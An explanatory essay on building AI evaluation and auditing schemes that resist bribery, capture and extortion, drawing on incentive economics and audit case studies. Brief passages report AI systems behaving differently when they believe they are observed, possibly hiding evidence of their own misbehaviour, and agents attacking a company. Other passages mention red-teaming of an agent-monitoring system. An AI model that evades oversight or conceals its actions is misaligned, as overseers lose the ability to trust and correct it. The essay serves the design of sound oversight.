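# Designing layered evaluation and auditing of AI systems to resist collusion and bribery

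## The parties, the layers and the ways a report can be bought

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, that ends in a report. Evaluators usually give the system questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a system can break into a computer network or help with a biological weapon. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying, and some examine a company's safety procedures. AI companies run many of these tests themselves, but they also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessment to include evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about the safety of the most advanced models.

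Outside reports matter because a company's own claims are weak evidence when it has money at stake. But a company that gains from a clean report also has a reason to buy one, and it can offer cash, future contracts, privileged access or jobs. To resist this, a scheme has to arrange payments and checks so that whoever writes a false report loses more than they gain.

The *developer* is the company whose system is evaluated and which gains from a favourable report. The *evaluator*, which may be a person, an organisation or another AI system, tests the system or the company's practices and reports on them. The *overseer*, such as a regulator, a licensing body or a company board, relies on the reports and sets the rules and payments. Each level of checking is a *layer*. A *second-layer checker* examines the evaluator's work, usually with a *re-check*, which repeats some of the tests to see whether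 the report was true.

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A developer would gain $30 million if its system received a pass it didn't deserve, and the evaluator's fee is $2 million. The important feature is that the undeserved pass is worth fifteen times what the evaluator earns by honest work.

### One evaluation, from contract to release

Suppose the overseer will allow the developer to release a new model only if an outside evaluator reports that the model gives no serious help to someone planning a biological attack. If the developer chooses the evaluator, it can look for a lenient one and has no need to bribe anyone. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites experts who worry about evaluators' independence because OpenAI and Anthropic pick their own reviewers.

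The developer and the evaluator then agree on scope, access and time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release, but got four. NPR noted that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators. A developer can use these terms to skew a report even if every statement in it is true.

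During the tests, the evaluator can put little effort into prompting the model or drop the runs that went badly. The developer can hand over a different version from the one it plans to sell. After the tests, the evaluator has to decide whether a model that answers some dangerous questions well and others badly gives "serious help". Either answer may be defensible, so a decision made as a favour to the developer is hard to detect.

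The draft report usually goes back to the developer, who may ask for deletions on grounds of security or trade secrets. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that she expects politics and commerce, rather than technical need, to decide what gets deleted. If there is a second layer, its checker then repeats a sample of the tests. This helps only if the developer can neither influence which tests are repeated nor pay the checker as well.

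Last, the overseer makes a decision based on the information that has reached it. Outsiders often see only the developer's own summary, the "system card" that accompanies a new model, which can contain little detail about how the results were produced. Testing also tends to take more than one round. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a release decision. Each round gives the developer another chance to replace an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

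### Five kinds of corrupted report

*Collusion* is a secret agreement, explicit or tacit, between parties under scrutiny to mislead the overseer for shared gain. A *side payment* is anything of value given secretly or informally to secure a false report. A cash *bribe* is the simplest case. In the invented example, the evaluator finds that a simple trick gets the model to give usable help with a pathogen. The developer offers the evaluator's director part of its 30 million through a sham consulting contract, and the finding disappears from the report. Reporting from the autumn of 2026 focuses on conflicts of interest and bargaining power in AI evaluation and describes no proven bribe. This is weak reassurance, since the parties to a successful bribe have every reason to keep quiet.

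*Capture*, which needs no such offer, is an evaluator's gradual leaning towards a developer it depends on, often because it hopes for the next contract. The conditions for it already exist. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one working inside the company, and will pay for the work directly; the two firms already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator in that position does not need a threat to know that a harsh report might harm its other business with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and says it takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed a milder dependence. It has an incentive to keep relations cordial because it works with unreleased models and can use companies' products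 without paying for all the computing power involved. Neither case is evidence that anyone has slanted a report.

Evaluators can also collude with each other. Suppose the overseer hires two evaluators to test the same model, so that each will expose the other's omissions. Both find the same weakness. Each knows that omitting it is risky only if the other reports it, so they agree, perhaps informally, to leave it out. The developer may have paid them both, but two evaluators who fear a quarrel with an important client can also reach this agreement without a bribe.

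An evaluator that *skips the work* takes the fee and reports on tests it did not run. For example, a contract might call for 400 test scenarios on a new model, and the evaluator might run 60 and fill in the rest with last year's results from an older model. The developer may not know, and may even be harmed if the new model has a fault the developer would have wanted to fix.

When an evaluator openly describes its work as limited, readers can give the report less weight, which they can't do if the report falsely lists tests as done. SecureBio published the number of days it got. The outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face had six days on site in all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they wrote that they had to leave much of the analysis to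 AI agents with markedly worse judgement than human researchers.

*Extortion* reverses the roles. The evaluator finds the developer's safeguards sound but threatens to report them as inadequate unless the developer gives it a generous consulting contract. A developer that must pay for a pass whether or not its system is safe has less reason to build a safe one. At present the threat looks weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluation. That would correct the imbalance, but it would also give evaluators the leverage to extort developers, who would need their approval.

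These distinctions matter because fixing one failure can worsen another. For example, a bonus for adverse findings makes an evaluator more expensive to bribe, but it also makes an extortionist's threat more credible.

All five differ from *honest error*, in which the evaluator does the work, reports what it believes and is wrong. Such errors are easy to make. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, varied the user's identity while keeping the tasks the same. They found that models tended to answer AI-lab employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator could therefore do everything right and still see more cautious behaviour than other users would.

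An overseer usually cannot tell from a single report whether an evaluator honestly missed a fault or was bribed to ignore it, because in both cases the system passes and the fault shows up later. Over many reports the difference may become visible, since honest mistakes can fall in either direction while bought reports lean towards whoever is paying. A penalty for every false pass also hits evaluators who were merely unlucky, and they will want higher fees for the risk or leave the trade. More time and better tests reduce honest errors, but they don't change the report of an evaluator who has already decided what to write.

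### Hard and soft evidence

How easily an evaluator can lie depends on the kind of evidence it reports. An evaluator can hide *hard evidence* but cannot forge it, while *soft evidence* can be both hidden and made up.

A logged test run is the standard example of the hard kind. If a machine outside the evaluator's control records every prompt, action and score, the evaluator can omit a run from its report but cannot produce a log of a run that never took place. This gives limited protection, because a clean report is largely a claim about absence ("we saw no dangerous behaviour"), which an evaluator can fake by hiding runs. Giving the runs serial numbers helps, because it reveals when one is missing. The log must also be out of reach of everybody with an interest in it, including the system under test. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour,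 and argued for treating the tools that record their activity as critical to security.

A judgement that a safety practice is adequate is soft. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Among other things, METR had to assess the "adequacy of information" behind the major claims. Anthropic's document relied substantially on unpublished material, such as internal monitoring and a survey of how the model was used inside the company. Two competent and honest reviewers could disagree about whether that information was adequate, and no log would show which was right.

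Most reports mix hard and soft evidence. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are the hardest of these because the company wrote them before the reviewer asked. An interview answer is much easier to tailor to the review. If the evidence is hard, the developer can bribe the reviewer only to stay silent, and a reviewer attempting extortion cannot invent a failure, though it could still threaten to withhold a result that clears the developer. Soft evidence lets the reviewer justify either a pass or a fail from the same facts, so it can sell the pass or threaten the fail.

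### The layers in place in late 2026

Developers test their models first, and outsiders then provide a second layer by examining either the model or the developer's own assessment of it. METR, for example, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and in October and November 2026 it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee and a Redwood employee also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

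In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended, both during and after training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt this approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

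On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. technical and operational controls within the company;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
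3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they identify.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. No layer in that account repeats the external evaluator's tests. The developer's own board committee comes closest to an overseer.

The pledges have since become contracts that give evaluators different levels of access and independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Reuters reported that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but that SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, needs approval to publish.

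OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo, for example, will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and can choose which staff they speak to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which had been the main purpose of embedding assessors. Thezvi's objection is fair, because checking whether a company keeps its promises is a different job from testing its models, and one the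 company would find more awkward.

All of this still depends on consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that legislation should cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, but the proposal is not binding.

### What a designer has to settle

In the invented example, the developer can spend up to 30 million dollars on a bribe and the evaluator earns 2 million, so the scheme cannot rely on professional pride alone. To deter a false report, exposure must be likely enough, and the resulting losses large enough, that no payment suits both sides. A scheme is *collusion-proof* when the largest side payment the developer would offer is too small for the evaluator to accept, a condition that can be written as a short inequality.

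A scheme that would hold even if every evaluator would take a bribe does not require the overseer to know anything about their character, but it may be expensive. Cheaper schemes depend on the *honest share*, the proportion of evaluators who report what they find whatever anyone offers them. If the overseer overestimates that share, the scheme will fail without any visible sign.

According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic funds Accenture's work itself, is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own money, and concedes that standards for funding remain unsettled. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Outside funding means the developer no longer controls the evaluator's fee, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to access the model.

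## Calculating what a false report is worth and what prevents it

A bribe goes through only if the developer is willing to pay at least the lowest amount the evaluator would accept. To prevent bribery, the overseer needs that amount to be higher than the most the developer would pay.

An evaluator that has found a fault can report it or hide it. If it reports the fault, it collects whatever bonus B the overseer pays for a well-founded adverse report. If it hides the fault, it gives up that bonus and runs a risk p that someone will expose the false report, which would cost it L in penalties and lost business. On average, then, lying costs it B + p·L. In return it gets a bribe b, though it values each dollar of bribe at only k dollars. It accepts when

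k·b ≥ B + p·L.

A dollar spent on a secret payment is usually worth less than a dollar to the recipient, because secret payments tend to take the form of favours. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains that the parties avoid cash because anyone who discovers a cash payment has proof of the deal. Defence contractors, for example, give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say that they hired them for their talent. A favour can also be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, in which case k is above one. Early access to an unreleased model, for instance, might cost a developer almost nothing and be worth a great deal to a research group.

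The developer gains G from an undeserved pass and loses P if someone exposes the deal, which happens with probability p, so it will pay at most G − p·P.

In the invented example there is no bonus, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 million costs the evaluator 2 million on average. Since it values a bribed dollar at fifty cents, it wants a bribe of at least 4 million. The developer would pay up to 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 20 million. Any bribe between 4 and 20 million leaves both better off than an honest report would. Their bargaining skill affects the size of the bribe but not whether they make a deal.

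The scheme is therefore collusion-proof when

B + p·L ≥ k·(G − p·P).

With the invented figures the left side is 2 and the right side is 10, so the scheme fails by 8 million.

The evaluator's fee of 2 million is not in this condition because the evaluator keeps it whether or not it lies. A higher fee helps only indirectly, by giving the evaluator more future income to lose (the next section covers the evidence on fees). The invented L of 20 already equals the fees from ten evaluations.

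### What it takes to close the gap

The table gives the value each quantity in the invented example would have to reach if the others stayed the same. The last column shows the average penalty an honest evaluator would suffer if it mistakenly gave an undeserved pass in one evaluation out of twenty and the overseer, unable to tell mistakes from fraud, punished both alike.

| Quantity (invented figures, $ million) | Now | Needed | Honest evaluator's average penalty per evaluation |
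|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for an adverse report, B | 0 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of exposure, p | 10% | about 21% | 0.21 |
| Evaluator's loss on exposure, L | 20 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Developer's loss on exposure, P | 100 | 260 | 0.1 |
| Developer's gain from the pass, G | 30 | 14 | 0.1 |

A loss of 100 million is fifty times the fee, and no small evaluator could pay it. Economists call this problem *limited liability*. Because a party cannot lose more than it has, a penalty of 100 million deters a firm worth 20 million no more than a penalty of 20 million would. Even METR's $71 million of commitments would not cover the loss. An honest evaluator would also lose a quarter of its fee, on average, to penalties for mistakes, which might drive it out of the market while a dishonest firm with no assets stayed.

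A higher probability of exposure is easier for small evaluators to bear, and it deters both the evaluator and the developer. In the invented example, each extra percentage point adds 0.2 million to the evaluator's expected loss. It also cuts the developer's highest offer by 1 million, which would have been worth 0.5 million to the evaluator. At 30%, the developer's expected penalty cancels its whole gain, so it has no reason to bribe even an evaluator with nothing to lose. Raising the probability of exposure is therefore the most useful measure for an overseer who must work with small evaluators, although it requires paying someone to repeat the tests.

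The overseer pays the bonus, so the evaluator needs no capital for it. If one model in four deserves an adverse report, a bonus of 8 million costs an average of 2 million per evaluation, which doubles the bill in this hypothetical example. Combining measures is cheaper, since a bonus of 2.4 million is enough when the probability of exposure is 18%.

The developer's side of the condition deserves more attention than it gets, because developers have more money to lose. In a model of a worker and a corruptible supervisor, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, note that unlimited penalties on the worker would solve the whole problem, because a worker who faces ruin never shirks and the penalty never has to be imposed. They rule this out by assuming limited liability, but a large AI company can lose far more than its evaluator can. The obstacle is legal, since an overseer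 needs the authority to impose a penalty of 260 million. The overseer could also reduce G by letting each report unlock only a limited release, so that no single pass is worth more than 14 million to the developer.

### Tirole's model of a supervisor who can hide evidence

The condition above is related to, but simpler than, a model that Tirole published in 1986. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains that model step by step. An owner employs a worker whose task may be easy or hard, and only the worker knows which. When the task is easy, the worker can work slowly, produce only what a hard task would have yielded, and claim the task was hard. To prevent this, the owner pays a premium for high output.

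The owner then hires a supervisor, who sometimes obtains proof of how hard the task was and sometimes learns nothing. The proof cannot be forged, so the supervisor can lie only by claiming to have found nothing. If the supervisor honestly reports proof that the task was easy, the owner can demand full effort without paying the premium. The worker therefore offers the supervisor part of the premium to hide that proof. A supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing.

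The owner can offer a reward for disclosing proof that a task was easy, large enough that the worker cannot outbid it. Alternatively, the owner can pay the worker a smaller premium, which gives the worker less to protect but also less reason to work hard.

Tirole's model assumes that secret deals work without friction and that no outsider ever exposes them, so k = 1 and p = 0. The condition then becomes B ≥ G, so the reward must cover everything the other party gains from the concealment. Under these assumptions, the invented example would need a bonus of 30 million. It needs only 8 million because a bribed dollar loses half its value and exposure is possible. An overseer who relies on the lower figure is assuming that both conditions hold, and may know little about either.

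The parallel with AI evaluation does not extend to the premium. The owner pays the premium and can cut it, whereas an AI developer's gain comes mostly from customers and investors.

Tirole's analysis covers only collusion-proof schemes, in which no bribe takes place, because an owner can achieve without bribery anything it can achieve with it. Suppose the premium is 30 and the worker would pay the supervisor 12 of it to hide the proof. The owner can foresee this deal and instead promise 12 to the supervisor and 18 to the worker whenever the supervisor discloses the proof. Both get what they would have had with the bribe, so they have no reason to collude, and the owner pays the same 30 but learns the truth. This argument holds only if the owner can adjust each payment without affecting the others, which a threat of extortion prevents.

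The cost of preventing collusion depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral supervisor cares only about average income. Mookherjee explains that the threat of collusion then costs the owner nothing, because the owner can in effect sell the business to the supervisor, who then has no one to deceive. In the invented example, a risk-neutral evaluator would accept a one-in-four chance of an 8 million bonus in place of its flat fee of 2 million, and the overseer would pay the same on average.

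A small nonprofit with salaries to pay can't work on those terms, since it would earn nothing in three evaluations out of four. It also needs a flat fee, and the more it dislikes uncertainty, the larger the fee the overseer has to pay. A supervisor who refuses all risk won't accept any payment that depends on what it finds. The owner then has to eliminate the worker's premium, and output falls.

Even this supervisor is worth hiring if it costs little. It will disclose proof that the task was hard, because that helps the worker, and the owner can trust the proof since nobody can forge it. Similarly, an evaluator entirely on the developer's side would pass on genuine evidence that favours the developer. This is less useful in AI testing than it sounds, because hiding test runs is enough to fake a clean report.

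The 1986 model also treats a secret deal as if a court would enforce it. In his earlier paper, Tirole argued that people keep such deals in practice mainly because they deal with each other repeatedly and can reward each other later. He concluded that organisations may benefit from keeping relationships between supervisors and the people they supervise short, and cited outside consultants, French civil servants who move between posts, and anonymous journal referees. Embedding evaluators inside an AI company for long periods goes against this advice, but it may still be the right choice because evaluators also learn where to look over a long stay.

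### Soft evidence and noisy tests

*Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) recounts Tirole's argument that a supervisor becomes less useful as evidence gets harder to verify. In his framework, supervision is useless when the evidence is soft, meaning that no one can verify any of it. A bribe can then buy any report, so the two colluding parties choose whichever one pays them most.

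This conclusion depends on the supervisor knowing everything the other party knows. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) studies a producer who knows its own costs and a supervisor who sees only a rough indication of them. The supervisor must propose a secret deal without knowing how much the producer stands to gain from it. Asking a high price earns the supervisor more from some producers but drives others away. Some deals that would have benefited both parties therefore fail or are distorted, and the owner can design payments to exploit this.

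In a variant of the invented example, suppose an undeserved pass is worth either 30 or 16 million to the developer, with equal probability, and the evaluator doesn't know which. The developer's highest offer is then either 20 or 6 million. If the evaluator asks for 6 million, it always gets a deal but gains only 1 million after allowing for the risk of exposure. If it asks for 20 million, it gains 4 million on average, so a greedy evaluator will ask for 20 million even though the bribe then fails half the time.

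Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that a supervisor is most useful when it knows something about the producer's costs but does not know them exactly. A supervisor that has no information about costs is useless, but so is one that knows them exactly, because it can then name the perfect price for a deal with the producer and the two behave as one. This result is not a reason to give AI evaluators less access. In the paper's model, a single hidden number, the producer's cost, is both what the supervisor reports on and what determines the value of a deal. In AI evaluation these are separate, so an evaluator can know a great deal about a model's dangers while knowing little about what a pass is worth to the company. An overseer should want the evaluator to remain ignorant of that value.

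If tests sometimes go wrong, a rule that forces the supervisor to report exactly what the test showed will punish people for the test's errors. Che and colleagues analysed a supervisor who watches two workers. With some probability she sees correctly who worked, and otherwise she sees one of the four possible combinations at random. If that probability is 60%, she gets a false result 30% of the time, because one in four random results is correct by luck. When the pay scheme gives both workers good reason to work, a result showing that both shirked is almost certainly wrong, and punishing them for it would weaken their reason to work. Allowing some collusion between the supervisor and the workers can correct such mistakes.

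This result, which developers might like to cite, has a narrow scope. Tolerating collusion is best only when the supervisor's accuracy is moderate. An accurate supervisor does better under a collusion-proof scheme, and a very inaccurate one is not worth using. The benefit also disappears when there is only one worker, as is usually the case when an evaluator assesses a developer. Che and colleagues advise improving supervision rather than relying on tolerated collusion.

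### How a bonus invites extortion

A police officer who earns a reward for each driver caught running a red light is harder to bribe. But the reward also gives a dishonest officer a reason to accuse drivers who stopped. Khalil and colleagues use this example to show why rewards meant to prevent bribery can encourage extortion.

In the invented example, suppose the overseer introduces the bonus of 8 million and the evaluator finds that the model is sound. If the evidence is soft, the evaluator can invent a failure. Assume that invented failures come to light as often as bought passes, one time in ten, and again cost the evaluator 20 million. The evaluator then gains 8 million from the lie and loses 2 million on average, so the developer has to take a threat to report an invented failure seriously. The threat is empty only if the bonus is no more than p·L, or 2 million, but stopping bribery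 requires a bonus of at least 8 million, so no bonus can do both.

*Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) derives the same conflict for officials who grant permits. A permit is worth G to the applicant, and an official who makes the wrong decision faces an expected sanction. To prevent bribery, the pay for refusing a permit must exceed the pay for granting one by at least G minus the sanction. To prevent extortion, the difference must be no larger than the sanction. Both conditions can hold only if the sanction is at least half of G, or 15 million for a permit worth 30 million.

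Raising the probability of exposure or the evaluator's loss can make it possible to set a bonus that stops both bribery and extortion. In the invented example, a bonus of 3.3 million does this if the probability of exposure rises to about 17%. A bonus of 5 million does it if the evaluator's loss rises to 50 million, provided the evaluator has that much to lose.

An appeals process may be the cheapest fix. Invented failures should be easier to expose than bought passes, because a victim of extortion has a reason to complain, while both parties to a bribe keep quiet. If appeals exposed two in five invented failures, a false accusation would cost the evaluator 8 million on average, enough to cancel the gain from the 8 million bonus. Khalil and colleagues also think that appeals can deter extortion, but warn that the process works imperfectly, partly because officials may dismiss complaints as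 malicious.

Requiring hard evidence also helps prevent false reports. If the overseer pays the bonus only for a logged and repeatable failure, the evaluator gains nothing from an accusation it cannot document.

When neither remedy is available, Khalil and colleagues conclude that the owner should always prevent extortion but may do best to allow some bribery. In their model, the supervisor can fabricate evidence only with the worker's help, much as a police officer could swap a blood sample if the driver cooperated. When she finds nothing, the worker is tempted to bribe her to join in fabricating proof that the job was done. To prevent this, the owner must reward her for admitting that she found nothing. But that reward also tempts her to extort the worker by threatening to hide genuine proof of good work. The owner can stop both abuses only by paying the worker the same amount whether she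 finds proof or nothing, which wastes much of what she learns. It is cheaper to allow the bribe when she finds nothing. The bribe then acts as a rough fine on workers who have no proof, whereas extortion takes money from workers who have proof.

This is a poor guide for AI evaluation. The bribe works as a fine only if it is large enough to hurt the worker, and Khalil and colleagues show that the advantage vanishes when the worker has all the bargaining power and pays almost nothing. Kokotajlo describes something close to that case, with AI companies dictating terms to their evaluators. The model used by Khalil and colleagues also leaves out third parties, so a bribed report in it raises the owner's costs but doesn't put a dangerous system into public use.

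Economists disagree about whether tolerating bribery is wise, even within such models. *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2023) models a producer who hides its costs, rather than a worker who hides its effort as in Khalil and colleagues, and finds that the owner loses nothing by eliminating both bribery and extortion. It also finds that the owner gains nothing from a supervisor who has less bargaining power than the producer, because the producer can threaten the supervisor until it approves whatever the producer wants to report. The paper connects this with reforms in India and Italy that stopped firms and mayors from choosing their own auditors. The result suggests that an overseer should consider who appoints the evaluator before considering the size of the bonus.

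### Letting the developer report itself

Angelucci and Russo propose a way to keep the bonus without letting the official use it as a threat. After the inspection but before the official decides, the applicant may report that it failed to comply. If it does, the government refuses the permit and pays the official a bonus. Otherwise, the official decides and is paid the same whether the permit is granted or refused.

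With the invented figures, the overseer would pay the evaluator a bonus of 8 million only if the developer admitted the fault. A developer with a sound model admits nothing, so the evaluator would earn no bonus from a false accusation and would risk a penalty. It therefore passes the model. A developer with a dangerous model expects an adverse report anyway and might as well admit the fault. The evaluator has no reason to hide the fault for a bribe, because the highest bribe, 20 million, is worth 10 million to the evaluator and only 8 million after accounting for the risk of exposure, the same as the bonus. A small reward, such as a refund of the application fee, would give the developer a positive reason to admit the fault.

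The scheme's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to check whether the admission is true. Because officials must be paid a bonus, Angelucci and Russo recommend the scheme only where the harm it prevents is large compared with that cost. In the version published in the *International Economic Review* (Angelucci and Russo, 2022), the official only recommends a decision to the government, and self-reporting still plays the same role.

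Applying this to AI requires some care because the model assumes that the applicant sees the same result as the official, just as a driver who knows his cargo can predict what the scales will show. A developer and an evaluator might honestly disagree about whether a model gives "serious help" to an attacker, and a developer that expects to win the argument won't confess. Confessing could also bring lawsuits or frighten investors, and a refunded fee would hardly make up for that.

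The model also covers only one decision, whereas AI companies test, repair and test again. If an admission delays release by only a few weeks, a developer could leave an easily repaired flaw in its AI system, admit to it, take a share of the evaluator's 8 million, and pass in the next round. Tirole identified the underlying problem in 1985, using the example of a factory engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the engineer earns more for reporting more faults and can secretly share the money, both profit when the worker makes faulty pieces. An overseer using self-reports would therefore have to make each admission cost the developer more than its possible share of the bonus, but not so much that nobody admits anything.

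## Choosing who pays the evaluator and what the payment depends on

A developer that pays its evaluator can capture it without offering a bribe. Suppose the evaluator expects to earn 6 million from future contracts with the developer, and would lose them if it reported a serious fault. If the risk of being exposed for staying silent costs it 2 million on average, the evaluator expects to be 4 million better off staying silent.

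Influencing an evaluator through contract renewals is cheaper for the developer than bribery and harder to prove. The evaluator values a dollar of bribe at fifty cents but a dollar of contract income at a full dollar. The developer would have bought further evaluations anyway, so it spends nothing extra. An investigator has no secret deal to uncover, and a company may change suppliers for many legitimate reasons. The developer doesn't have to drop every critical evaluator. If an adverse report lowers the chance of renewal by more than a third, the evaluator expects to lose more by reporting honestly than by risking exposure.

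Renewals also make open bribery harder to stop. The bonus needed to prevent a bribe rises from 8 million to 14 million, because it must also make up for the lost contracts. Raising the probability of exposure to 30% would leave the developer no reason to pay a bribe, but would only just offset the value of the renewals.

### What happened when bond issuers paid for their ratings

Credit rating agencies are the best-known evaluators paid by those they evaluate. A company borrowing through bonds usually pays an agency to grade how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the grade without paying for it. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies of how this arrangement affects the grades.

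Strobl and Xia compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods could explain why the agencies' ratings differed, but there is no obvious reason for a method to vary with the value of the client.

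Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities made by bundling many loans. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. The agency had people who could do better, so ignorance alone can't explain the poor ratings. Bribery isn't needed to explain the results of either study.

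American reforms mostly did not change this relationship. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. Charging upfront helps against a client that would pay only for a grade it liked, but in the invented example it would not affect the 6 million in future contracts. Federal laws restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued unsuccessfully for forcing companies to rotate their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

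### Selling developers more attempts

An AI evaluator can also sell advantages openly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models decide for some of these parties, and in others, simple rules do. In one case, the evaluator has a conflict of interest. Companies pay it a fee for each model they submit and can also pay for early access. They submit several versions and keep the best score.

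This arrangement can inflate scores without anyone lying. Suppose luck typically moves a model's score by about 2 points in either direction. The best of ten attempts will then average about 3 points above the model's true level, so a company that can afford ten attempts will look better than an equal rival that can afford only one. Dave and colleagues examine the worry that funders will mistake inflated scores for quality and give capital to the companies that submit most aggressively instead of those that serve users best.

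Their evidence for this is thin. They call the exercise a small-sample comparison, and the effect on market concentration changed direction depending on whether language models or simple rules planned for the companies. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts a real market. The arithmetic of repeated attempts doesn't depend on the simulation, though, and an overseer could address the problem by requiring the evaluator to publish every attempt.

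### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different way of paying can produce more honest reports comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits the factory three times a year, measures pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

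Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

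Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They took all 473 plants that the rule covered in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 of them for a new scheme that ran through 2009 and 2010. The remaining 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
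- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits, and half of them took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

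Near the end, the researchers also re-checked some plants outside the scheme, without warning their auditors. The re-checks showed that the ordinary market worked badly. Auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but the re-checks put the true figure at about 56%. The difference, 29 percentage points, is the rate of false compliance reports.

The pattern of readings suggests that the auditors made numbers up. For soot and dust, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to please a clean plant would have no reason to make it look dirtier, but one that skipped the measurements might well write down a safe-looking number for every plant.

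Under the new scheme, false compliance reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme. The same firm could therefore be fairly honest at one plant and not at another in the same season, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining. Some false reporting remained, as 39% of soot and dust readings in the new scheme still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

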